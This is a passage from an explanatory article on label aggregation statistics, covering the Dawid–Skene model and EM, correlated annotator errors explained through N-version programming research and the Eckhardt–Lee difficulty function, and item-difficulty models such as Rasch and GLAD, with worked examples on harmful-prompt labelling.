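# Item difficulty and correlated error in crowdsourced label aggregation models

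## How does the Dawid–Skene model infer true labels from annotators who disagree?

Label aggregation is the statistical problem of inferring each item's correct label when several annotators have labelled it and some of them are wrong. An item is anything that needs a label, such as a chest X-ray, a sentence or a chatbot prompt. An annotator is any source of labels, such as a radiologist, a paid crowd worker or a language model. Medical statisticians worked on the problem long before crowdsourcing existed, because doctors disagree about patients and a definitive test is often too risky or too expensive. Many of the models now in use extend one that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. Their model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given an item's true label. Items that are hard for everyone violate this assumption, and much later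 work tries to adapt the model to handle them.

A company wants to know which of 10,000 prompts ask for something harmful, so it has three annotators answer yes or no for each one. They split two against one on many prompts, and there is no answer key. Experts could settle the disputed cases, and their verdicts (gold labels) would be treated as the truth, but experts are slow and expensive. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) describes a harder version of this problem in cancer screening. Only a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is malignant, so developers often train diagnostic software on the opinions of several radiologists instead.

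### What a majority vote throws away

The obvious way to resolve disagreement is to take a majority vote. Raykar and colleagues object that this treats all annotators as equally good, so two novices who share a misconception outvote one expert. Majority voting also ignores the direction of people's mistakes. If an annotator flags nearly every prompt as harmful, their "harmful" labels provide very little information, but their "not harmful" labels provide a lot. Majority voting also ignores how rare harmful prompts are, and it gives the same label for a two-to-one split as for a unanimous vote, without showing that the split is less certain.

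Doing better requires a description of each annotator, and two numbers are enough for yes/no labels. Sensitivity is the probability that the annotator says yes when the true label is yes. Specificity is the probability that the annotator says no when the true label is no. An annotator who says yes too readily has high sensitivity and low specificity. Raykar and colleagues imagine that each annotator has two biased coins, one for truly positive items and one for truly negative items, and flips the matching coin to decide whether to report the true label or its opposite.

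With more than two classes, the model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix. The entry $C^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $\ell$ to an item whose true class is $k$. Each row corresponds to one true class and sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of correct labels. With two classes, the diagonal entries are the sensitivity and the specificity.

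### The model and its likelihood

Dawid and Skene's model is a latent class model, meaning that an unobserved class generates the labels that people observe. For each item $i$, nature first draws a true class $z_i$, which comes out as class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the prevalence of that class. Each annotator $j$ then draws a label $y_{ij}$ from row $z_i$ of his or her own confusion matrix. If $N$ items each receive one label from each of $J$ annotators, the probability of all the observed labels is

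$$L(\pi, C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}} \right).$$

The outer product runs over items. The sum runs over the $K$ classes an item might belong to, because its true class is unknown. The inner product multiplies across annotators, which requires their errors to be unrelated.

If one somehow knew the prevalences and the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true class straight away:

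$$\Pr(z_i = k \mid y_i) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j C^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful. Annotator A has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.95, annotator B has 0.8 and 0.9, and annotator C has 0.6 and 0.6. A labels one prompt harmful, while B and C label it harmless. The probability that the prompt is harmful, A catches it, and B and C miss it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0072. The probability that the prompt is harmless, A raises a false alarm, and B and C label it correctly is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0243. The posterior probability of harm is therefore 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0243), or about 0.23.

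So the majority's "harmless" label is still more likely to be correct, but the prompt is more than twice as likely to be harmful as a random one, and a cautious company might well want to review it again. The same calculation for the other split votes shows how much the model's results can differ from a simple vote count.

| A | B | C | Majority | Posterior probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
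| yes | yes | yes | harmful | 0.96 |
| yes | yes | no | harmful | 0.91 |
| yes | no | yes | harmful | 0.40 |
| yes | no | no | harmless | 0.23 |
| no | yes | yes | harmful | 0.12 |
| no | yes | no | harmless | 0.06 |

A yes from A alone is stronger evidence of harm than a yes from both B and C when A says no. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a similar case in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), where two of three annotators choose a category but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11.

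Raykar and colleagues show that this calculation is a weighted vote. On the log-odds scale, each yes adds a fixed weight equal to the logit of the annotator's sensitivity plus the logit of their specificity, where the logit of $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Here A's weight is about 5.1, B's 3.6 and C's 0.8. The prevalence and the annotators' error rates determine the total weight needed for even odds, which is about 6.4 in this example.

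If an annotator says yes 90% of the time regardless of the item's true label, both rows of their confusion matrix are the same, so the model gives their labels zero weight. Passonneau and Carpenter note that a heavily biased annotator can be wrong often and still be informative, because the model estimates the bias and corrects for it.

### Conditional independence

Here is the assumption behind the inner product, written out:

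$$\Pr(y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iJ} \mid z_i = k) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \Pr(y_{ij} \mid z_i = k).$$

The Dawid–Skene model assumes conditional independence, meaning that given the true label, one annotator's error doesn't change the probability of another's. If a prompt is harmful and A has missed it, the chance that B misses it too is still B's usual 20%. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* and other papers compare the model to a naive Bayes classifier, which treats an object's features as independent given its class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as "a simplified version of reality" that has nonetheless been a workhorse of the field.

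The conditional independence assumption allows annotators' labels to be correlated across all prompts, and only rules out correlation within the harmful prompts or within the harmless ones. In the example, A says yes to 13.5% of all prompts and B to 17%. If their labels were independent, both would say yes to about 2.3% of prompts, but the model predicts 7.65%, and the correlation between the two sets of labels is about 0.42. The labels are correlated because both annotators are responding to whether the prompt is harmful, and this shared response makes aggregation possible.

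Suppose B copies A's answers instead of reading the prompts, an extreme violation of the independence assumption. A's yes alone raises the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.67. B's yes adds no information, but the formula counts A's evidence a second time and raises the probability to 0.97. Annotators seldom copy this blatantly, but Raykar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the assumption "is not true in general", and Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticize the model for leaving out differences in difficulty between items.

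### Estimating everything at once

So far we have assumed that the confusion matrices are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. This looks circular, because scoring the annotators requires the true labels, and inferring the true labels requires the annotators' scores. Dawid and Skene solved this problem by treating the true labels as missing data and using the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some data are missing.

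The algorithm keeps a table $T_{ik}$ of the current probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$. It commonly starts with the share of annotators who chose $k$ for that item, in effect a soft majority vote. It then alternates between two steps.

The M step re-estimates the parameters as if the probabilities in the table were fractional counts:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad C^{(j)}_{k\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=\ell} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}.$$

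The E step puts these values into Bayes' rule, exactly as in the worked example, to get a new table:

$$T_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j C^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The M step estimates each annotator's accuracy from fractional counts. For example, say four prompts currently have probabilities of harm 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and an annotator labeled the first two harmful and the other two not harmful. The expected number of harmful prompts is 2.0, and the annotator caught an expected 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 of them, so the estimated sensitivity is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Annotators who tend to agree with the current consensus gain weight, their votes shift the consensus, and the cycle repeats until the likelihood stops rising.

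The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but this only guarantees a local maximum, and Raykar and colleagues suggest restarting from several different points. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (2011), observe that the algorithm never moves if every item starts out equally likely to belong to every class. The rows of each annotator's confusion matrix are then identical, so no label carries any information, and the E step returns the class probabilities it started with. Swapping the names "harmful" and "harmless" throughout, along with the matching rows of every confusion matrix, also leaves the likelihood unchanged. Analysts choose between the two versions by assuming that most annotators do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators are adversarial, the model "cannot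 separate the truth from the lies".

Estimating the model from yes/no labels takes at least three annotators, according to a count in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988). With $J$ annotators there are $2J + 1$ unknowns (a sensitivity and a specificity for each annotator, plus the prevalence), and the data supply $2^J - 1$ independent frequencies. Two annotators give 3 frequencies for 5 unknowns, which is not enough, while three give 7 frequencies for 7 unknowns.

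*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid–Skene to combine the labels of only two language-model classifiers. Those labels alone could not have determined the answer, so the result depends on the 400 human gold labels that set the starting values and on priors that favour accurate classifiers.

In one example, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Walter and Irwig present the maximum-likelihood estimates alongside those obtained by treating the majority reading as correct.

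| | Miss rates of readers 1, 2 and 3 | False-alarm rates | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority as answer key | 0.145, 0.250, 0.158 | 0.014, 0.037, 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.235, 0.356, 0.251 | 0.011, 0.035, 0.010 | 0.054 |

Scoring people against a majority that includes their own votes makes them look more accurate than they are. The standard errors on the miss rates are large (0.11 to 0.17), so this data set alone does not prove the gap is real, but its direction is what one would expect. Reader 1 alone flagged 23 men, and a majority vote clears all of them. Putting the maximum-likelihood estimates into Bayes' rule gives each of these men a 27% chance of having the condition, or about six true cases in the group, because the other two readers each miss at least a quarter of cases and so cannot confidently rule it out.

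Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3. The model estimates 7 unknowns from 7 frequencies, so no degrees of freedom remain to test its fit.

The method can be tested directly when the true labels are known. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a modified Dawid–Skene model to a system that names the organ shown on a tissue slide, with one vote for each view of the slide. EM recovered the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without using any true labels.

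### The anaesthetists, and the limits of the method

Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate individual error rates even when the patient's "true" response is unavailable. In the abstract, they describe EM as "a slow but sure way" of obtaining these estimates. In their data, five anaesthetists, working from a standard form, graded 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart. Skene later co-authored a larger study with ten anaesthetists and 200 patients, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980).

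The model must estimate 63 free parameters from 45 patients: 60 entries in five four-by-four confusion matrices and 3 prevalences. Zhao and colleagues, crediting the 1979 paper, caution that with so many parameters it would be naive to expect the optimality that holds in theory for large samples. The 1979 fit shows symptoms of this in its certainty about patients whose labels were split. Patient 36 received four labels of category 3 and three of category 4, and the fit put him in category 4 with probability 1. Patient 3 received four labels of category 2 and three of category 1, and the fit put the patient in category 2 with probability 1.

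The model becomes this certain when it estimates a probability as zero. When few patients belong to a category, the M step can easily estimate that an anaesthetist never gives them a certain grade. If that anaesthetist gives a patient that grade, the zero in the product rules out the category, whatever the other anaesthetists say. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) avoids this by putting weak priors on each row of an anaesthetist's error matrix and averaging over plausible parameter values. Each prior is equivalent to about eight imaginary past ratings, 60% of them correct. The resulting fit gives patient 3 probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 for categories 1 and 2, and makes category 3 the most likely for patient 36.

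Zhao and colleagues have a different diagnosis: they call the prevalence parameter redundant and drop it. This seems wrong, because Walter and Irwig say three annotators are enough to estimate prevalence, and Pullin and colleagues keep it in the model and still get moderate probabilities.

A subtler problem is that Dawid and Skene treated the three readings by the same anaesthetist as independent evidence. A doctor who misjudges a form once because of temperament or training will quite likely misjudge it the same way again, but the likelihood function counts the repeated mistake as though three different people had made it.

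### One error rate per annotator

People often simplify the Dawid–Skene model for small data sets and for theoretical work. Pullin and colleagues list two simplified versions. One uses a single confusion matrix for all annotators, and the other gives each annotator a separate accuracy for each class and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong answers. On the anaesthetists' data, the second version predicts left-out patients worse than the full model does, by 11.7 log units with a standard error of 3.2. (The paper's text describes the second version as better, but its figures support the full model.) This result makes sense because most of the anaesthetists' errors are off by a single grade, which evenly spread errors cannot represent.

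The simplest version for yes/no labels gives annotator $j$ a single error rate $e_j$, so that sensitivity and specificity both equal $1 - e_j$. Each vote then adds weight $\ln\big((1-e_j)/e_j\big)$ to the label it supports. If half the items are truly positive, an annotator with a 10% error rate (weight 2.20) outvotes two colleagues with error rates of 20% and 40% (combined weight about 1.8). If all the error rates are also equal and below one half, a simple majority vote picks the label that the model considers most probable.

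The single rate also makes independence easier to check. With two rates per annotator, errors can correlate slightly across all prompts even when they are independent within each class. A and B from the worked example both err more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which gives their errors an overall correlation of about 0.006. With a single rate this effect vanishes, and two independent annotators should both be wrong on a fraction $e_1 e_2$ of the items. Three independent annotators who each err on 10% of items should produce a wrong majority on 2.8% of them and a unanimous wrong answer on 0.1%.

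## Why do annotators who work separately still err on the same items?

People usually expect annotators to err independently because annotators work separately. They never see each other's labels, so one person's mistake should not make another's more likely. Software engineers once made the same argument about separately written programs. They could check it more easily, because running a program on a million inputs costs far less than paying people to label a million prompts.

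### N-version programming

Software that shuts down a reactor or moves an aircraft's flaps needs to work even if it contains a bug. Hardware engineers guard against worn-out parts by installing spare parts that can take over or vote, but copies of one program all contain the same bug. In N-version programming, N teams separately write the program from one specification. All N versions run on each input, and a voter outputs the majority result.

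Multi-version programming was in use by the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes an Airbus A310 system in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for traffic around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red when they disagreed.

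If separately written programs fail independently, the chance that all N fail together is roughly the Nth power of the chance that one fails. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million. Engineers hoped this would bring further savings. Some proposed testing software without an answer key, by running two versions on many cases and accepting the output wherever they agreed, much as a company might accept a label when two annotators agree.

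### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people solving a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work apart. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a fresh set for each program so that a common test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

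This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already run on several million test cases. Each input required 241 output values, and a discrepancy in any one of them counted as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, we would expect two or more to fail on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

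| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | practically 0 |

Knight and Leveson's test statistic for total shared failures was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures for that pair would be 0.3. The excess therefore can't be explained by students at one university sharing a teacher.

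Some of the shared faults are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid on paper but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer looked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In a questionnaire, the student programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

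One possible explanation is that some parts of any problem are harder than others. Knight and Leveson also suggest that, in software, compilers and tests may catch one-off faults and leave mostly shared ones. Similarly, a screening quiz could remove careless annotators and keep those with a common misconception.

Vague instructions are a third possible explanation. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the 1986 result partly to shared readings of an ambiguous specification. But Knight and Leveson say that none of the common faults they examined came from ambiguity, and that an earlier experiment had exposed the specification's unclear passages. They wrote the specification, so they have a stake in this, but the cosine and straight-line faults do look like gaps in the programmers' mathematics.

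The experiment was limited by its use of students, a single problem, and programs of only 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it strongly, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Voting still helped a lot in this experiment, though far less than the theory had predicted. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid the technique, although trios of the same programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. The published counts also show a large improvement. The average program failed on 702 inputs per million. If any two failures defeat a vote of three, the average trio failed on about 37 per million, compared with about 1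 if the programs had failed independently.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed interest in N-version programming now that language models write code cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with the same missile specification, using AI coding agents instead of students, and again finds that voting among programs does better on average than a single program.

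### The difficulty function

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, explains why separately written programs should fail together even if the programmers never communicated and had no common teacher.

Imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them whose program fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty function. Now draw two programmers at random, separately. On a particular input $x$, the first one's program fails with probability $\theta(x)$ and so does the second one's, and neither outcome affects the other:

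$$\Pr(\text{both fail on } x) = \theta(x)\,\theta(x) = \theta(x)^2.$$

So far this is complete independence. But inputs also arrive at random, and nobody knows in advance which one is coming. If input $x$ turns up with probability $Q(x)$, the probability that both programs fail on the next input is an average over inputs:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

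The last step is the definition of variance. The first term, the squared mean, is the result if we assume independence. The second term is the error in that result, and it can't be negative. It is zero only when $\theta$ is the same for every input (apart from inputs that never occur), so Eckhardt and Lee conclude that programs from such a population fail independently if and only if every input is equally difficult. They thought this unlikely in most applications.

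They illustrate the point with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26. The coins don't influence each other, but a tail on the first makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the second more likely too. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard.

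The variance also gives the error correlation. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $\theta$. Each program's failure is a yes/no event with probability $\mu$ and so has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the covariance of two failures is $E[\theta^2] - \mu^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. Therefore

$$\varphi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Eckhardt and Lee warn that rare errors need not be nearly independent, because dependence comes from the spread of $\theta$. Knight and Leveson's counts for the missile programs imply that the average pair failed together on about 13 inputs per million, while independence predicts 0.36. If the students are a fair sample of a larger population of programmers, $\theta$ has a standard deviation of about 0.0035, five times its mean of 0.0007. The correlation $\varphi$ is only about 0.018, which most people would consider negligible, yet the programs failed together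 about 36 times as often as independence predicts.

### From programs to annotators

Nothing in the derivation depends on the fact that the things failing are programs.

| Software | Labelling |
|---|---|
| Program | Annotator |
| Specification | Labelling guidelines |
| Input | Item |
| Failure on an input | Wrong label on an item |
| How often each input occurs | Mix of items within one true class |
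| $\theta(x)$, the share of programmers whose program fails on $x$ | $\theta(x)$, the share of annotators who mislabel $x$ |
| Gold program | Gold label |

The Dawid–Skene model allows an annotator to have different error rates on harmful and harmless prompts, so it can account for a difference in average difficulty between the two classes, but not for variation in difficulty within a class. Such variation arises, for example, when some harmful prompts are blatant and others hide the request in fiction. If the annotators are random draws from one pool, conditional independence requires $\theta$ to be constant among the harmful prompts and constant among the harmless ones.

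Joint errors are harder to detect in yes/no labelling than in multiversion software. Two faulty programs may produce different wrong outputs, and a voter can then at least detect the disagreement. Eckhardt and Lee count this as a joint failure, just as they count identical wrong outputs, because they assume that nobody could take over in time. With yes/no labels, two annotators who are both wrong must agree, and their agreement looks exactly like that of two annotators who are both right.

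Another mismatch is that Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes the average pair from a population, whereas a company usually has three particular people. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, separates the two cases carefully. For two particular annotators, the covariance of their errors is

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong})\Pr(\text{both right}) - \Pr(\text{only the first wrong})\Pr(\text{only the second wrong}).$$

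The covariance between two annotators' errors is the probability that both are right times the probability that both err, minus the probability that only the first errs times the probability that only the second errs. It can be negative, for instance when the two never err on the same item. For accurate annotators, though, the probability that both are right is close to 1, so even a small rate of joint error can outweigh the second product. Salako notes that among the 27 missile programs, every pair that ever failed together had positively correlated failures.

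### A worked example

Take the harmful prompts in a data set, and suppose that 90% of them are easy and 10% are hard. Annotators miss an easy one with probability 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.41. They work separately and are equally good. The mean error rate is

$$\mu = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.05,$$

and the probability that two annotators both miss the same prompt is

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.1681 = 0.0169.$$

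If errors were independent, two annotators would both err on an item with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The actual probability is 0.0169, nearly seven times as high. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of $\theta$, and dividing it by 0.05 × 0.95 gives $\varphi \approx 0.30$.

When one annotator misses a prompt, Bayes' rule gives an 82% chance that the prompt is hard, because hard prompts produce 0.041 of the 0.05 total error rate. The second annotator's chance of missing it is then 0.82 × 0.41 + 0.18 × 0.01, or about 34%, up from 5%.

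| | Shared difficulty | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two annotators both wrong | 0.0169 | 0.0025 |
| Three annotators all wrong | 0.0069 | 0.000125 |
| Majority of three wrong | 3.7% | 0.7% |

All three annotators miss the same prompt 55 times as often as they would if they erred independently. Checking each annotator against gold labels would not reveal this, because an error rate of 5% looks respectable. But a majority vote of three only reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.7%, and a vote of five reduces it to 3.3%. If errors were independent, a vote of five would reduce it to 0.1%. Almost all the remaining errors are on the hardest tenth of prompts, where each annotator is only a little better than a coin flip.

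If the hard prompts had fooled more than half of the annotators, extra votes would have made the majority label more likely to be wrong on those prompts. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting is on average at least as good as a single program if $\theta(x)$, the probability that a program fails on input $x$, never exceeds one half. On inputs where $\theta(x)$ is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to fail as the number of voters grows. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises when more are added. In a milder example, no more than 10% of programs fail on any input. Five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with shared difficulty it takes seventeen.

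The correlation of 0.30 depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. If only 1% of the harmful prompts were hard, the same annotators would have an error correlation of about 0.11. A value of $\varphi$ measured on one data set therefore may not hold for another with a different mix.

### Annotators who find different items hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that everyone comes from a single pool. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989), the versions can come from two different development processes, such as teams that use different programming languages or testing methods. Each process has its own difficulty function. The same argument as before, applied to one program from process A and one from process B, gives

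$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = \mu_A\,\mu_B + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)\big).$$

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. In labelling, the two processes might be crowd workers and doctors, or people and a language model.

Let pool A be the annotators from the example. Pool B has the same error rates, 0.01 and 0.41, but finds a different tenth of the prompts hard. So 80% of prompts are easy for both pools, and the other 20% are hard for exactly one of them. The probability that one annotator from each pool will both miss a prompt is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0041 = 0.0009. This is lower than the 0.0025 it would be if their errors were independent, and far lower than the 0.0169 for two annotators from the same pool.

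This is the theoretical case for mixing kinds of annotator, but there is little evidence that anyone gets a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that the two groups' difficulty functions were positively correlated in the missile experiment. The one negative case came from an experiment they call rather contrived, in which errors were planted deliberately. Salako describes a study of thousands of entries to an online programming contest, in which programs written in different languages still had positively correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues think two processes will probably always differ somewhat. In that case, a mixed pair does better than the single-pool formula predicts for equally reliable versions, even if their failures aren't independent.

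Accuracy also matters. An annotator whose errors are uncorrelated with pool A's can still be a worse partner for a pool A annotator than another member of pool A. Suppose that this annotator errs on 40% of harmful prompts, easy and hard alike. The annotator and one from pool A will then both be wrong on 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of the prompts, compared with 1.7% for two people from pool A.

### Who found it first?

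Item difficulty entered label aggregation models more than twenty years after the software engineers' theorem. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model has no item difficulty. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) added it with GLAD, a model that gives each annotator an ability and each image a difficulty.

Psychometricians, who study mental tests, used this kind of argument before the software engineers did. By the 1960s they had built their models on local independence, the assumption that a person's answers to different questions are independent once you fix the person's ability. The answers correlate across a population because ability varies. Eckhardt and Lee's argument has the same form with the roles reversed, and it carries over to labelling, where different annotators' errors correlate because items vary. Littlewood and Miller note an exact duality in the software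 model, in which the choice of program and the choice of input can be swapped. GLAD's pairing of ability with difficulty resembles a psychometric test model much more than anything in the software papers.

"Rediscovery" is therefore a fair description of the basic mechanism, in which errors are independent at a given difficulty and correlated once difficulty varies. It is less fair as a description of how each field used that mechanism. Test designers welcome correlation between questions because it shows that they measure the same ability. Eckhardt and Lee treated correlation as a limit on the benefit of redundancy and calculated its effect. They also didn't need to estimate $\theta(x)$ for any particular input, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could for a new system, because it would take a large number of separately written programs. Labelling projects routinely collect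 several labels per item, so they have at least a little data on each $\theta(x)$, but they usually lack the answer key that an examiner has and that the gold program supplied.

There is little sign that the labelling researchers borrowed from the software engineers. A single search for labelling papers that cite Knight and Leveson or Eckhardt and Lee found none, but it could easily have missed one. The two fields also use different words for the same quantities, which makes any link harder to spot. For example, *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines an error correlation as the average, over items that share one true label, of the product of the classifiers' deviations from their own accuracies. For two classifiers, this is the covariance that Salako computes for two particular programs, restricted to a single true class. Like Salako, the paper distinguishes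 correlation in a given sample from the process that produced it.

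## How do GLAD and item-response models represent difficulty?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula needs only the spread of difficulty across a set of items, but a label aggregation model has to estimate how reliable a two-to-one vote on a particular prompt is. Most aggregation models that account for difficulty use equations from psychometrics.

### Tests with an answer key

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test taker $j$ an ability $\alpha_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

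$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j - d_i)}}.$$

The log-odds of a correct answer are $\alpha_j - d_i$, the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a harder question lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Someone with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3.

The two-parameter logistic model also gives each question a discrimination $\delta_i$, which multiplies the gap:

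$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_i(\alpha_j - d_i)}}.$$

If $\delta_i = 2$, a person one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a person one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If $\delta_i = 0.5$, these rates are 62% and 38%, so the question does little to separate people who know the subject from people who don't.

Both models start from a record of right and wrong answers, which an examiner can make only with the answer key. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) links the responses, the key and the record of correct answers so that any two determine the third. A company labelling prompts has only the responses, so it has to estimate the key along with the abilities and difficulties.

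### GLAD

GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) does this for images that people sort into two classes. Whitehill and colleagues wanted to use workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and expected both the workers and the images to vary a great deal. The probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$\Pr(y_{ij} = z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}.$$

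The ability $\alpha_j$ can be any number. An annotator with ability 0 is guessing, large positive values mean near-perfect labels, and negative values mean that the annotator tends to give the opposite of the true label, out of malice or because they misread the instructions. The parameter $\beta_i$ is always positive and measures how easy the item is, so Whitehill and colleagues take $1/\beta_i$ as its difficulty. An annotator of ability 1 is right 95% of the time when $\beta_i = 3$ and 62% of the time when $\beta_i = 0.5$. As $\beta_i$ approaches 0, every annotator's accuracy approaches 50%.

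Whitehill and colleagues describe an image with infinite $\beta_i$ as one that even the most obtuse annotator always labels correctly. This holds only for annotators with positive ability, because those with negative ability are most reliably wrong on the easiest images.

GLAD models item difficulty, but it gives each annotator a single ability, so unlike Dawid–Skene it does not distinguish sensitivity from specificity. This can matter a lot when one class is rare. If 10% of prompts are harmful, an annotator who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the prompt is right on only 18% of all prompts. Dawid–Skene ignores this annotator. If all the prompts are equally difficult, GLAD instead estimates $\alpha_j \beta_i = \ln(0.18/0.82) \approx -1.5$ and counts each "harmful" label from this annotator as evidence that the prompt is harmless.

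### How the algorithm fits it

Whitehill and colleagues fit GLAD with EM, and the E step again applies Bayes' rule to each item. With $s_{ij} = +1$ for a yes and $-1$ for a no, the posterior log-odds of a yes are

$$\ln \frac{\Pr(z_i = 1 \mid y_i)}{\Pr(z_i = 0 \mid y_i)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \beta_i \sum_j s_{ij}\,\alpha_j.$$

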